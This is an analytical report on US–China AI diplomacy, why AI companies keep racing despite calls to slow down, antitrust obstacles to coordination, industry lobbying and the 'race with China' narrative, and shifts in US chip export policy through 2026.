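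These divisions could delay or weaken an agreement, but they don't fully explain why the talks have been so modest. When Trump agreed to the alert system in September, he also said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership in AI. Krasner might have pointed out that the president's own reluctance was enough to keep the talks modest, even without obstruction from any ministry.

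### The cost of seeming to yield

Leaders may also avoid a deal that would make them look weak. Audience costs are the political losses a leader suffers at home for backing down from a threat. Kai Quek of the University of Hong Kong has studied a second type, the losses from entering a conflict after promising to stay out.

Both governments had made restraint on AI harder to defend. Before the Washington summit, Trump called fears of extinction from AI a "sick conspiracy" to give China an advantage. Chinese leaders and state-backed media accused the head of Anthropic of "fearmongering" to give the United States an advantage. Anyone who believed either claim would think that limiting AI helped the rival country.

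Quek and Alastair Iain Johnston examined this kind of pressure in a 2015 survey experiment in China, in which respondents judged a Chinese leader who made concessions in a territorial crisis. Approval rose above the baseline if the leader referred to China's peaceful identity, cited the cost of conflict to its development, accepted United Nations mediation or promised economic sanctions instead of force. It fell below the baseline if the leader backed down after American military threats, especially among nationalists and hawks. An American threat meant to force a concession on AI could therefore make it harder for a Chinese leader to concede.

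In *Win-Win Deescalation* (2024), Quek and John Koo ran an experiment during the US-China trade war to test "win frames", which leaders who back down can use to present the retreat to the public as a victory. Some of these frames led people to see a win and reduced public disapproval of the Chinese government for de-escalating. But the American government could undermine Beijing's efforts by using the same frames, even if the United States was the one backing down.

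Both countries have described their summits in this way. Liu (2026), in *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing*, observed that after the May meeting in Beijing, Washington advertised deals while Beijing advertised a doctrine. The two accounts were compatible because each side claimed a different success. Claims about AI have been more direct. Asia Times (2026) reported that Chinese state media and commentators thought Washington wanted AI talks because it feared China was gaining the advantage. This explanation may help Chinese readers accept the talks, but Americans can read it too, and it would give opponents of the talks a good argument.

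Calling a deal "win-win" may not be enough to secure domestic approval either. Quek and Eddy Yeung found that when both countries gain from trade, people want their own country to gain more. A leader might therefore have to claim that their country gained more, and the other leader would have to deny it.

Governments can sometimes make it easier for each other to back down. In another set of experiments, Quek found that a government faced less public disapproval for backing down when the other side reassured it, appealed to shared norms or made a counterthreat. For example, Washington could praise an AI safety rule that Beijing had already adopted, so that Beijing could agree to it without seeming to obey Washington.

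These studies concern trade and territory, and they measure what respondents think, not what leaders fear. The political scientists Jack Snyder and Erica Borghard examined historical crises and concluded that audience costs rarely matter much, partly because leaders avoid threats that would trap them. Trump's shift supports their conclusion, since he called minimal guardrails positive two months after expressing reluctance about guardrails. But it is easy to praise guardrails that nobody has defined, and a president who accepted foreign inspectors in American data centres might face much higher audience costs.

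### The case for starting small

Two and a half years of talks have produced very little compared with the most ambitious proposals. Yet an incident channel and a regular dialogue are close to what negotiators should seek, under Putnam's theory, when few possible agreements would win domestic approval. Few people have a strong reason to block them, and they might prevent a dangerous misunderstanding.

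Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the two countries need a habit of talking before an emergency. An official who already knows a counterpart in Beijing will find it easier to ask whether an intrusion was an accident. In Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, says that working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms could make stability more durable than the two leaders' friendship can. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests that the governments could begin by exchanging nonsensitive technical information, but warns that distrust could hinder even this.

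Coordination could also start below the national level. In the Yuyuan Tantian commentary, the California state senator Jerry McNerney says that Washington may move slowly and that his state could go first. California regulates many of the leading AI companies, so it could develop reporting rules for others to copy. But it can't make a treaty with China, and Washington might object to anything that resembled one.

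A hostile state may also take small steps just to appear cooperative. In Kydd's two-round model, it does so when α, the importance of the first round relative to the second, is below 2*t*, where *t* is the probability the other side assigns to its being benign. If joining the incident channel were 5 percent as important as a later limit on training, a hostile state would join whenever the other side saw more than a 2.5 percent chance that it was benign. Joining would therefore reveal almost nothing about whether a government would honour a limit.

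Using the channel could reveal more. A line between two capitals does not guarantee that both sides will talk. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. If either government promptly reported an embarrassing failure in one of its own models, with details the other could check, it would be taking a risk that a government planning to cheat would have more reason to avoid.

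## Why AI companies keep racing when they say they would prefer to slow down

An international limit on AI would mostly restrain companies, and in 2026 many people at those companies said they wanted to slow down. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier companies, which develop the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for slower progress in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The race has still continued because, according to the employees, every company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow".

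### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure as a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability, *c*, between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. It then chooses a level of safety, *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Its score is *c* − *s*, so precautions lower its score, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

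In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is called enmity. When *e* is 0, a team does not care who wins, and when it is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Enmity can be high even between companies that don't hate each other, because a firm that would go bankrupt if it came second also has a strong reason to take risks.

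Suppose that nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. If one of *n* teams cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/*µ*, and winning instead of an equally careful rival is worth *se*. But the team already had a 1/*n* chance of winning, and in that case the cut only adds risk. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss:

*se*/*µ* = 1/*n*, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*).

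If *µ* is at least *en*, they choose complete safety.

With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 percent and each can expect a payoff of 0.25. If both took complete precautions, they would still be equally likely to win, and each could expect 0.5. But either team could then raise its expected payoff to 0.54 by cutting its safety to about 0.82, which would reduce the other's to 0.33.

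The table gives the probability of disaster when *µ* = 1. The formulas hold only for small values of *µ*, and the 42 percent comes from a longer formula for larger values.

| What each team knows | Formula | Two teams, *e* = 1 | Five teams, *e* = 1 | Two teams, *e* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 1 − *µ*/(*en*) | 50% | 80% | 0% |
| Only its own | 1 − *nµ*/((*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)) | 67% | 83% | 56% |
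| Everyone's | 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) | 67% | 83% | 42% |

Lower enmity between teams always reduces the danger. More teams usually increase it, except when teams know only their own capability and *µ* is large. In that case, only weak teams take big risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors.

Surprisingly, information makes the race more dangerous in this model. When every team knows the others' capabilities, the leading team chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by *e*. Suppose it leads by 0.2 and *e* is 1. If it chose a safety level of 0.6, the second team could win with a level just under 0.4, and would do so because a nearly 40 percent chance of success is better than losing. The leader therefore has to cut its safety level to 0.2.

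This doesn't mean that AI companies should hide their progress from each other. The teams in the model can't make agreements, so they never need information about whether a rival is keeping one. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build. In the model, precautions can only slow a team down, whereas a real company might win customers by being safer.

### Money, staff and the safest hands

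Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time on 19 November 2026. It raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest such sale ever, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. Investors who buy at that price are paying for future growth, which would be hard to deliver with ageing models. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that while Amodei was warning about commercial incentives, Anthropic was preparing for the sale and advertising a potential market of $30 trillion.

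Commitments to future spending can give a company a reason to keep racing. A company that has agreed to rent data centres for years has to pay for them whether or not it trains a new model, and it may need the new model's revenue to do so. Past spending is no good reason to keep racing, since that money is gone whether or not the company slows down.

Shareholders also bear only a small part of the risk. Suppose a faster schedule adds a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cost the world $100 trillion and make the company worthless. The expected cost to the world is $1 trillion. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, its shareholders' expected loss is only $15 billion, so the faster schedule is profitable for them if it adds more than that to the company's value. Having more competitors can make the problem worse. *The Tragedy of Productivity* explains that in simple models where competitors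 share the harm equally, each one bears less of it as their number grows, while the temptation to race stays the same.

AI companies often pay researchers partly in shares, which gives the researchers a similar financial interest in speed. The July statement shows that many of them are worried anyway. But the signatories didn't call on their employers to slow down alone, so signing it put little of their own money at risk.

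Researchers are scarce, so companies worry about losing them. A company could lose people who want to work on the most advanced models if it paused, or people who care about safety if it seemed reckless. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, argues that this scarcity gives AI workers bargaining power. In 2018, for example, Google employees pressured the company to abandon Project Maven, a military AI project. Reis also cites evidence that workers have resisted military work less in recent years.

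Amodei thinks competition for staff can make the whole industry safer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says other companies almost always become more interested in a practice after a few recruits have done this, an effect he calls a "Race to the Top". The effect is plausible, but the evidence for it is his own recollection. Staying ahead makes the effect stronger, but he concedes that it also speeds up the whole field.

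That essay also explains why somebody who fears AI might found a company to build it. If several companies are going to build powerful AI anyway, the risk depends on how carefully they do it, so a careful company could reduce the total risk by joining them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their jobs.

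Suppose, for illustration, that the founder thinks the existing company has a 15 percent chance of causing a disaster and that a new company would have a 5 percent chance. If the new company has an even chance of winning the race, its entry reduces the risk from 15 to 10 percent. But competition may also make both companies hurry. If hurrying adds more than 5 percentage points to each company's risk, the founder has made the world more dangerous, even if the new company is more careful than the existing one.

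Several founders could reason this way at once, but they can't all be running the safest company. Each knows their own company's precautions in detail and sees mostly the failures of other companies. Their overconfidence is much like that of two governments that each expect to win a race. But these founders think they are racing for everyone's benefit, which may make it harder for them to stop.

### Safety promises that depend on rivals

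In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which sets out the safeguards it requires for its most dangerous models. The new version allowed OpenAI to relax a requirement if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that this had happened and announce the change publicly. It would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

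Such a clause could encourage restraint, because a company gains no lead by cutting corners if its rivals can see this and immediately do the same. But the clause also ties OpenAI's standards to those of the least careful developer. The condition about overall risk may not prevent this, because once one dangerous system is available, a second may not seem to add much danger. Armstrong and colleagues describe a similar ratchet, in which teams repeatedly relax their precautions slightly in response to one another.

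Anthropic's 2023 policy committed it to pause if its models became too capable for its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) describes a critical statement whose organisers cite that decision. Amodei makes a looser promise in his November essay, where he writes that he believes it is possible to build AI safely and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

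OpenAI can use its exception only after a rival has done something specific, and it has to tell the public when it does. Anthropic gave up an obligation to stop, so it can continue without citing any rival's behaviour. Amodei's promise to stop depends on what Anthropic's leaders believe, which outsiders can't observe, so a rival deciding whether to slow down could rely on it only if that rival already trusted those leaders.

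Even in an assurance game, where each company would prefer to pause if the others did too, a company that expects its rivals to race may reasonably drop a promise to pause unilaterally. But companies watch one another for signs of restraint, so each abandoned promise gives the others less reason to keep theirs.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The delay would give the company time to improve the model's security and alignment (how reliably it behaves as its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more powerful models to areas such as alignment, as Rojas (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model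 pretraining to January*.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the six-week delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest rival, six weeks would be half its lead.

A six-week delay at one company seems to gain the world much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days (Lifland, 2026). The effect could be this small because the company's rivals keep training and its own researchers can keep using existing models.

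Anthropic also announced that it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. Amodei wants the industry to wait 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested such waits in the AI Futures Project's latest model of AI progress. A 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days and a 60-day wait by 126 days. These waits have more effect than the one-off training delay because they recur with every new model. But 126 days is much less than the extra "year or two" that Amodei had said in September could greatly reduce the risk.

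The mathematician Olle Häggström was scathing about the 14 days in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). He compares the industry to a car driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and says Anthropic is offering to slow down to 85 when it should stop.

Anthropic's shares rose on news of the delay, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). If investors want a return of 10 percent a year, postponing all of the company's future profits by six weeks would take about $16 billion off a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Investors may have thought that a reputation for safety was worth more than six weeks, or that Anthropic would lose very little time. We can't tell which from one rise in the share price, but it suggests that investors will tolerate a short delay, though it is much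 weaker evidence about a delay of two years.

Before the delay, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety had organised the most prominent criticism of Anthropic. *The MisAnthropic Statement*, published on 18 November, says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first". It accuses the company of using its safety reputation to attract investors and employees while weakening its pledges, and concludes that Anthropic "is not a safe AI company". More than 1,000 people signed it within a week. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Guillaume Verdon, who is known for wanting AI to advance faster, so they didn't all object for the same reasons.

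Amodei's essay, published 12 days later, gives Anthropic's side. He admits to many mistakes but says the company has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. He rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

We can judge whether Anthropic sincerely wants the industry to slow down better from its position on binding rules than from its six-week delay. A company that wanted a slowdown but expected its rivals to race might delay a model only briefly, and so might a company that mainly wanted good publicity. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that Amodei wants the law to block the training or release of models above certain capability levels unless safety improves too. Such a rule would affect the leading company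 first, and Karpf thinks that company is Anthropic. But strict rules can also protect a leader from smaller competitors that can't afford to comply. Companies do sometimes accept limits that bind their rivals too, as DuPont eventually did with the gases that damage the ozone layer.

### The competition-law problem

A binding agreement is the obvious way out of a prisoner's dilemma, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. If two airlines agreed to run fewer flights, passengers would pay more, and the law treats such deals harshly. A court might take a similar view of an agreement between AI companies to improve their models more slowly.

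Companies that agree to slow down together risk being sued. On 18 September 2026, six days after Amodei's first essay, four people who pay for AI chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They argue that the companies agreed to slow down and so reduced the value of paid subscriptions (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). Their evidence includes the leaders' public replies to the essay and the employees' statement from July. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking the government for regulation.

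This antitrust case may not succeed, since praising a proposal on social media is not the same as agreeing to carry it out. But it could still deter companies. Successful antitrust plaintiffs in the United States can recover three times their damages, so a company's lawyers may advise against even discussing a slowdown with rivals.

Amodei had foreseen the problem and written that the government should mediate talks between companies or at least grant "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, welcomed the idea of federal safety rules but said companies did not need to wait for an exemption or new laws to begin. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller also argues that companies have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

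They may disagree partly because they mean different things by cooperation. Companies can probably share a method for detecting dangerous behaviour without much legal risk, because the method makes their products better. Agreeing to delay those products is legally riskier, so the law is likely to discourage the kind of agreement that would do most to slow the race.

Good intentions may not protect companies from antitrust law when they agree to limit competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering could be dangerous. In 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected that defence. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case as a reason to doubt that a court could weigh safety benefits against harm to competition.

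Most of those experts opposed a formal exemption, and one recalled a long history of industries using safety as an excuse for standards that hurt competitors. Many wanted official guidance instead. Companies can already ask the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) for its view of a planned agreement. A favourable answer would make companies less afraid of a lawsuit, and the government could change its guidance more easily than Congress could change a law.

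Gold (2026), *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, reports that senators had secured a narrow antitrust exemption in the annual defence bill earlier that year. But Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, said there was "no world" in which he would let such powerful companies have one. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson questioned the sincerity of companies asking for both regulation and an exemption (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). When companies sought a broad exemption to coordinate a slowdown, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*).

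These officials have a reasonable concern. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge because having fewer competitors usually means less danger, but it also means higher prices and more power for those that remain. A law requiring every company to slow down would avoid the antitrust problem, since the companies wouldn't have to agree on anything. But President Trump has rejected calls for such regulation, and some companies spend heavily to influence Congress.

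### Chinese developers

Even a perfect agreement between American companies would leave out their Chinese competitors. In the racing model, companies that agreed to act together would become a single team, which could take precautions only until it used up its lead over the nearest outsider. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Lifland argues that reducing the risk to a very low level would take many years of slower development, so the United States would probably need an agreement with China.

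Chinese developers also have competitors at home. If Alibaba slowed down alone, it could lose customers to DeepSeek as well as to OpenAI. Some have investors to satisfy too. Zhipu and MiniMax both listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026.

Chinese AI companies have also made safety promises. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, Zhipu joined OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others in promising not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below limits they would set themselves. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed separate commitments that included testing their models for risks. The Seoul promise applies regardless of what rivals do, but each company can raise its own limits.

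Being behind changes a company's incentives. An American pause would give Chinese developers a chance to catch up. Roussel and colleagues describe this situation, in which the leader is willing to pause and the laggard is not. A joint slowdown might appeal to Chinese developers even less if it kept them in second place. Amodei's plan could look like that kind of slowdown to Beijing, because it combines safety talks with China and continued restrictions on chip exports.

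Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run the models. The developer can't recall a model once people have copied it. A promise to stop after discovering a danger therefore offers less protection with these models, and an agreement would have to require testing before release.

Beijing could impose a slowdown more easily than Washington if it wanted one. Chatbots already need a licence in China, so regulators could make every developer meet the same standard before release, and no company would have to trust its rivals to go first. But Reis notes that several official policies in both countries put AI innovation ahead of governance.

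Lifland wants American developers to pause their research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, while their government tries to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, the developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Amodei fears that a pause would let an authoritarian state win. They disagree partly about how China's developers and government would respond to an American pause, and no American company has paused long enough to find out.

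## Company lobbying and the idea of a race with China

American AI companies cite China as a reason they can't slow down, and they also influence what US officials believe about China. Many of them promote the race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are competing for advanced AI and that one of them will win. An official who accepts this claim will see little chance that China might hold back, so an agreement will seem pointless before anyone has proposed its terms.

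### How a private interest becomes a national one

The day after Donald Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in *The Washington Post* telling the new president that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang may have believed this, but such a war would also increase demand for what his company sold, and Scale AI had already won a $249 million deal with the Defense Department in 2022. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* begins with this advertisement and traces the argument back to 2017.

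Officials depend on the industry for expertise. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the National Security Commission on AI, which reported in 2021 and included many industry insiders. The commission warned about China's progress and recommended a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's spending on AI. Few officials had the time or training to check such advice, so they relied on experts, many of whom stood to gain from more spending on AI.

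People also move between companies and government. Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had been a managing director at Scale AI, and Trump's AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, had been a partner at the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. Tarun Chhabra, one of several officials behind the Biden administration's restrictions on chip exports, left government for Anthropic and defended such restrictions before the Senate on its behalf (Chhabra 2025). These moves don't prove that anyone changed their views for money, because companies tend to hire people who already agree with them.

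Research can also promote the idea of a race with China. After China published a national AI plan in 2017, the defence contractor Booz Allen and a Washington think tank said in a sponsored article in *The Atlantic* that the contest was at least as consequential as the space race. The foundation Open Philanthropy funded RAND and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, two research organisations that helped shape Biden's policy. It also funded fellowships that placed AI specialists in Congress and federal agencies.

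Companies also spend directly on politics and publicity. Nvidia, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund. Meta funds the American Edge Project, which ran television and Facebook advertisements about the race with China.

An official may therefore hear the same claim from a commission, a former colleague, a think tank and a television advertisement, and take it for a consensus. If all four relied on the same few people, the repetition should add little to the official's confidence in the claim. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an open secret in Washington that you can "attach the word China to anything and you can get it done".

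### What counts as regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry shapes rules to serve its own interests instead of the public's. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often want regulation because it can keep competitors out. An industry can also capture policy by preventing regulation altogether.

A small group can often defeat a much larger one because each of its members has more at stake. Suppose a safety rule would cost five AI companies $200 million each and be worth $10 to each of 340 million Americans. In total, the rule would cost $1 billion and bring $3.4 billion in benefits. But each company would pay lobbyists to stop it, while hardly anyone would write to a senator over $10.

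Companies know things that legislators need to hear, so lobbying by itself is not capture. In a 2014 book, the political scientist Daniel Carpenter and the historian David Moss argued that anyone alleging capture has to show what the public interest required, that policy moved away from it and towards the industry's interest, and that the industry deliberately brought this about.

In the main study of capture in American AI policy, Kevin Wei, Carson Ezell and two colleagues interviewed 17 policy experts in 2024 about how AI companies might capture regulation. The experts mostly worried that capture would lead to weak or missing rules, or to rules that overemphasized some goals. Agenda-setting, or influence over which problems officials discuss, came up in 15 of the interviews. Advocacy came up in 13, and influence over academic research in 10. These counts show which methods the experts find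 plausible but don't measure how often the methods work.

### California's safety bill and OpenAI's requests

In 2024 the California legislature debated SB 1047, which would have made developers test their most powerful models for catastrophic risks before release. It applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI companies, paid for a website that urged Californians to oppose the bill and warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

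Newsom vetoed the bill, but it isn't clear that the warning about China influenced him. He objected that the bill covered only large, expensive models when smaller ones could be just as dangerous. The industry was also divided, with OpenAI, Google and Meta opposing the bill and Elon Musk, who owned a competing AI company, supporting it. Anthropic said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

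The warning also left out China's own rules. China already required a licence for chatbots, so Chinese developers faced checks before release that American developers did not. Those checks have mostly covered political content, though, and we can't assume that Beijing would have copied California's tests.

OpenAI used the race argument more broadly in March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on its AI Action Plan. Transformer counted more than 30 mentions of China in OpenAI's submission and found that every policy proposal invoked it. OpenAI wanted faster construction of data centres, more use of AI by the government and greater freedom to train on copyrighted material. Some of these requests follow from the idea of a race, since a developer that can ignore copyright has more data to train on. But OpenAI used the same argument for every proposal, so it doesn't help officials decide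 which requests matter.

The finished plan opened by declaring a race for "global dominance" in AI. It called for fewer regulatory barriers, faster construction and more government purchases of AI, much as OpenAI had asked. However, Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office, almost two months before OpenAI sent its advice, so OpenAI may have been recommending policies the White House already favored.

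An older example is more damaging because it involved a factual claim. According to a *New Yorker* report that Transformer cites, Sam Altman told American intelligence officials in 2017 that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

### Political funds in the 2026 midterms

Leading the Future, the largest network of AI super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs are American political funds that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. The network's main donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The network wants light national regulation that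 overrides state laws, and says it opposes policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority".

A rival network, Public First, supports stricter rules and has significant backing from Anthropic. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei gave the network $1 million. Anthropic gave millions more to an affiliated nonprofit, on condition that it not spend the money on elections.

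The two networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate, Alex Bores, a New York state assembly member who had co-written the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent heavily against him, and Public First spent even more to support him. Bores lost, but Leading the Future did not gain an ally, because the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

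After that, the networks mostly avoided close races. Sledge found in late October that only 5 percent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. The largest exception was South Carolina, where funds linked to Leading the Future supported the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Stan puts their spending at $4.8 million, while *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) puts it at nearly $4.1 million. Graham lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". On the same night, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures.

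These defeats suggest that the spending won few votes, but the national swing toward Democrats explains some of them. Chow (2026) notes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress and that most of the Republicans supported by either AI network lost. White also counts nine defeats in twelve competitive races, but that total includes the cryptocurrency industry, which spent much more than AI companies in several of those races.

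The funds may still have gained influence. White describes a strategy of giving modest sums to candidates who are almost certain to win, partly to buy their loyalty. A fund can also deter legislators even if it loses a race. A state senator who watched Leading the Future spend more than $8 million against Bores might decide not to sponsor a safety bill, and that effect would not show up in election results.

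Most of this fight was over domestic rules, and an agreement with China hardly featured. Public hostility to data centres might make voters more willing to accept limits on AI, which would enlarge America's win-set. But many of those voters were worried about electricity prices and jobs, and might care very little whether China accepted the same limits.

### The dispute over chip exports

Nvidia and Anthropic agree that America must stay ahead of China, but Nvidia favours selling China chips and Anthropic opposes it. Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*, told senators on 3 December that the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology. On this view, every Chinese company that buys from Nvidia is one fewer customer for Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor. David Sacks, who was Trump's chief AI adviser, made a similar argument.

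Anthropic wants tighter controls on chip exports to China. Chhabra testified that access to chips and chipmaking tools was the most important controllable factor that could let China close the gap. *Anthropic CEO* (Harvey, 2026) quotes Amodei comparing the sale of AI chips to China with "selling nuclear weapons" to North Korea.

Each company's position matches its interests. Nvidia makes money selling chips. Anthropic buys them and competes with Chinese developers, so it benefits if those developers can't get enough chips. But in September 2025 Anthropic stopped serving companies anywhere with majority owners in China. That loses it customers, so a wish for profit can't fully explain Amodei's position.

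American export policy has gone back and forth. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) covers most of the changes, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) describes the rule Biden issued in his last days in office.

| Date | What the US government did | China's access to chips |
|---|---|---|
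| October 2022 | Required licences for advanced AI chips going to China | Tighter |
| January 2025 | Expanded controls on chips and model weights around the world | Tighter |
| May 2025 | Began to withdraw the January rule and stopped enforcing it | Looser |
| December 2025 | Announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers and pay the government 25 percent of the proceeds | Looser |
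| January 2026 | Began to consider H200 licences case by case instead of presuming refusal | Looser |
| November 2026 | Restricted overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter |

Under the January 2026 rule, shipments of a chip to China could not exceed half of what the seller had shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips first. The Commerce Department justified the change in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) as necessary for the "national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. Ten months later, it tightened its rules, again citing national security.

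Chinese companies that couldn't import the best chips had been renting them in other countries. The November rule closed this gap by requiring data centres that serve such companies to identify who is using their chips. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, adds that exporters need new licences for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees a higher risk that buyers will divert chips elsewhere.

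The rule followed reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer of Nvidia, may have diverted chips to China. At the December hearing, Senator Elizabeth Warren accused Huang of boosting profits "by putting America's national security at risk", as Hendrix (2026) puts it in *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*. Huang replied in his written statement that he did not believe Nvidia had sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them.

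Capture could explain why the government loosened its rules in January and was slow to act against Megaspeed, but so could diplomacy. Trump had discussed chip purchases with Xi in October 2025, shortly before he allowed the H200 sales. Associated Press' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that Trump suggested the commerce secretary may have delayed restrictions to avoid a "blow up" in relations with Beijing. A president who wanted better relations might have adopted much the same policy without lobbying. The 25 percent payment also gave the government a financial reason to allow sales. Nvidia also lost in November, which would be surprising if it controlled the policy.

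Neither company has settled whether selling chips helps Chinese AI more than it hurts Chinese chip makers. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and notes that Beijing was already subsidising its chip industry before the controls began. This suggests that Chinese chips won't replace American ones soon. But Anthropic also calls the controls "incredibly successful" and attributes the Chinese models' strength largely to loopholes and copying. This lets it say the controls are working if Chinese models fall behind, and blame gaps in the controls if they keep up. To test this explanation, we would need to know how well Chinese developers do without smuggled or rented American chips.

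### Is China racing to build AGI?

People who talk about an AI race don't always mean the same thing by winning. Many Biden officials thought the first country to build AGI might gain a lasting advantage. Under Trump, Sacks defined victory as a world that runs on American technology. Krishnan went further and called the idea that AGI was imminent "a distraction", though AI's progress in 2026 has made that view harder to defend.

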